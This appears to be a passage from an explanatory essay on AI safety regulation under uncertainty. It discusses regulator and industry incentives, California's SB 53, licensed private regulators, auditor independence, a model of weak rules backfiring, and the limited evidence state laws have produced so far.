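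Officials also have their own incentives. The economist Alex Tabarrok has long argued that the US Food and Drug Administration is too cautious because people blame it for approving a harmful drug but rarely for delaying a good one. Patients who die during the delay don't know that the drug would have saved them. An official who had to approve the tool in the base example would hear mostly from the 100 unhappy buyers, and might ban a sale worth 30 on average.

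Companies, by contrast, push for weaker laws. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that legislators weakened SB 53 after the technology industry lobbied them. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee says that the bill's requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 was removed to address opponents' concerns. Pressure from both sides could produce a law that is too strict in some places and too weak in others, and these errors would not necessarily cancel out.

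*Balancing Market Innovation Incentives and Regulation in AI* (Kevin Bryan and Florenta Teodoridis, 2024) questions the common assumption that regulation, rather than the market, determines how innovation turns out. Customers already pay for reliability, and a developer whose product malfunctions will lose some of them. A rule also changes which products companies try to build. The products they never start because of it are a loss that officials can easily overlook, since it is hard to see.

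These arguments are strongest against rules that tell developers how to build a model or forbid them to release it, and weaker against a duty to test. In the example, a perfect test is better than an untested launch whenever the chance of danger is above about 3%. A regulator who thinks the chance is somewhere between 5% and 20% therefore knows enough to require that test. The market argument also doesn't cover harm to people who aren't the developer's customers.

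### Reducing uncertainty and keeping options open

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose drastic measures against AI, but they want governments to make reducing uncertainty a policy goal in itself. They favour research on risks and better reporting of how people use AI and how it fails, because people who disagree about the danger can still agree on finding out more. Someone who expects AI to resemble electricity and someone who expects a catastrophe would both change their plans if they saw good enough evidence.

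*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench bad policies by acting early or leave people unprotected by waiting. SB 53 is an attempt to escape this dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. California's Department of Technology must also recommend changes to the law every year (Governor of California, 2025), which should help keep the rules up to date if legislators act on the recommendations.

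A related argument is that governments should preserve their options. A state can repeal a reporting duty fairly easily, but it can't build a reporting system during an emergency. The ability to switch off an AI system is another option, and it can be worth developing even if nobody is sure the technology is dangerous.

An emergency power can itself do harm, as the forced withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June suggests. California's proposal would let a developer challenge an order in court and would require officials to use the least restrictive measure that works. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would require the official who issued an order to justify it at a hearing, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Such limits would make it harder to keep a bad order in place, though they would not stop every one.

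Federal law can also rule out options. An early draft of the FRONTIER Act, published in June, would have restricted state laws for three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In its markup of *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, the Institute for Security and Technology warned that overriding state laws before working federal tests exist could leave a gap. A federal minimum avoids that gap and lets states try different rules that others can learn from, but companies would have to follow several sets of rules. The trade group CCIA estimates that replacing state AI laws with a federal one would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but Broadband Breakfast notes that this figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions about productivity and how fast people adopt AI.

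### Licensed private regulators

*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposes an approach for governments that don't know how to regulate AI. A government would set the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum rate of accidents, and license private regulators to achieve them. Every developer would have to hire one of these regulators. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would withdraw the licence of any that failed to achieve the outcomes it had set.

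This would address part of the ignorance problem, because officials would not have to choose the tests. It would also give someone a commercial reason to invent new ones. California seems to be moving in this direction, and Hadfield was an adviser on its November report.

The scheme works only if the government can observe the outcomes. It can count common accidents. But if one private regulator's clients have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster each year and another's have a 1 in 10,000 chance, both groups will probably go decades without one. The government would then have to judge the regulators' methods after all.

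Developers might also choose the most lenient regulator. Rif Saurous of METR told California's senate that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies. Newsom's advisers therefore suggest that the state consider deciding which auditor does each evaluation.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, supports that idea with a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported that emissions were just below the legal limit when they were above it. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and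 the factories then polluted less. Independence would make AI auditors more honest too, but the auditors in Gujarat had established methods for measuring smoke, and no such methods exist for a danger that nobody understands.

### When a weak rule makes products less safe

A safety standard that looks sensible can backfire if it applies to the wrong company. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose system and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use, such as medicine. Either can pay to make the product safer, which increases the revenue they share.

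Suppose two companies split a product's revenue equally. Each unit of safety brings in revenue of 4, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, each adds 1 unit, so the product reaches a safety level of 2 and earns 8. Each company gets 4, pays 1 and keeps 3.

Now a regulator requires the specialist to deliver a product with a safety level of at least 1.6, which is below the product's current level. This makes the product less safe, because the developer can now add no safety itself and rely on the law to make the specialist add it. Starting from zero, the specialist would have stopped at 1, but the law makes it go on to 1.6. The developer collects 3.2 and spends nothing, so it ends up with more than the 3 it made before. The specialist is left with 0.64.

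In this example, any minimum between 1.5 and 2 reduces safety. A lower one has no effect, and one slightly above 2 improves safety. The regulator can do better by requiring 1.2 from the developer and 2.4 from the finished product. Each company then keeps 3.36, more than it did without rules. Each had been adding too little because it received only half of what its extra safety earned, and the rules commit both to adding more.

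Laufer and colleagues find that weak rules backfire in a wide range of cases, but only if the rule binds the specialist alone, the developer would otherwise have spent something on safety, and the specialist was making a profit. This result counts against leaving general-purpose models alone and regulating only how people use them, but not against SB 315 and the similar state laws, which bind the developer. In the model, both companies can also see exactly how safe the product is, so it leaves out the shared uncertainty that makes testing necessary.

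### What these laws have revealed so far

There is little public evidence yet that these laws have produced new knowledge. SB 53 has applied for less than a year. California's Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised summaries of incident reports every year from 2027, and Illinois's first compulsory audits are more than a year away. Developers in Europe have had to evaluate their most powerful models since August 2025, but they can share much of what they find with the EU's AI Office in confidence.

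Investigators have used state power to obtain information that a company already had. According to California's complaint, OpenAI told them about dozens of incidents it had not made public. A general duty to report could reveal similar incidents at other companies.

Most of the tests that discovered something new happened because developers agreed to them. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol was voluntary, and AISI depended on OpenAI to supply models without their usual guardrails. Developers might run many of the same tests without a legal duty, so it is hard to tell what one would add. The clearest evidence would be a compulsory test or audit that found a serious danger the model's developer had missed, but there doesn't seem to be a public example.
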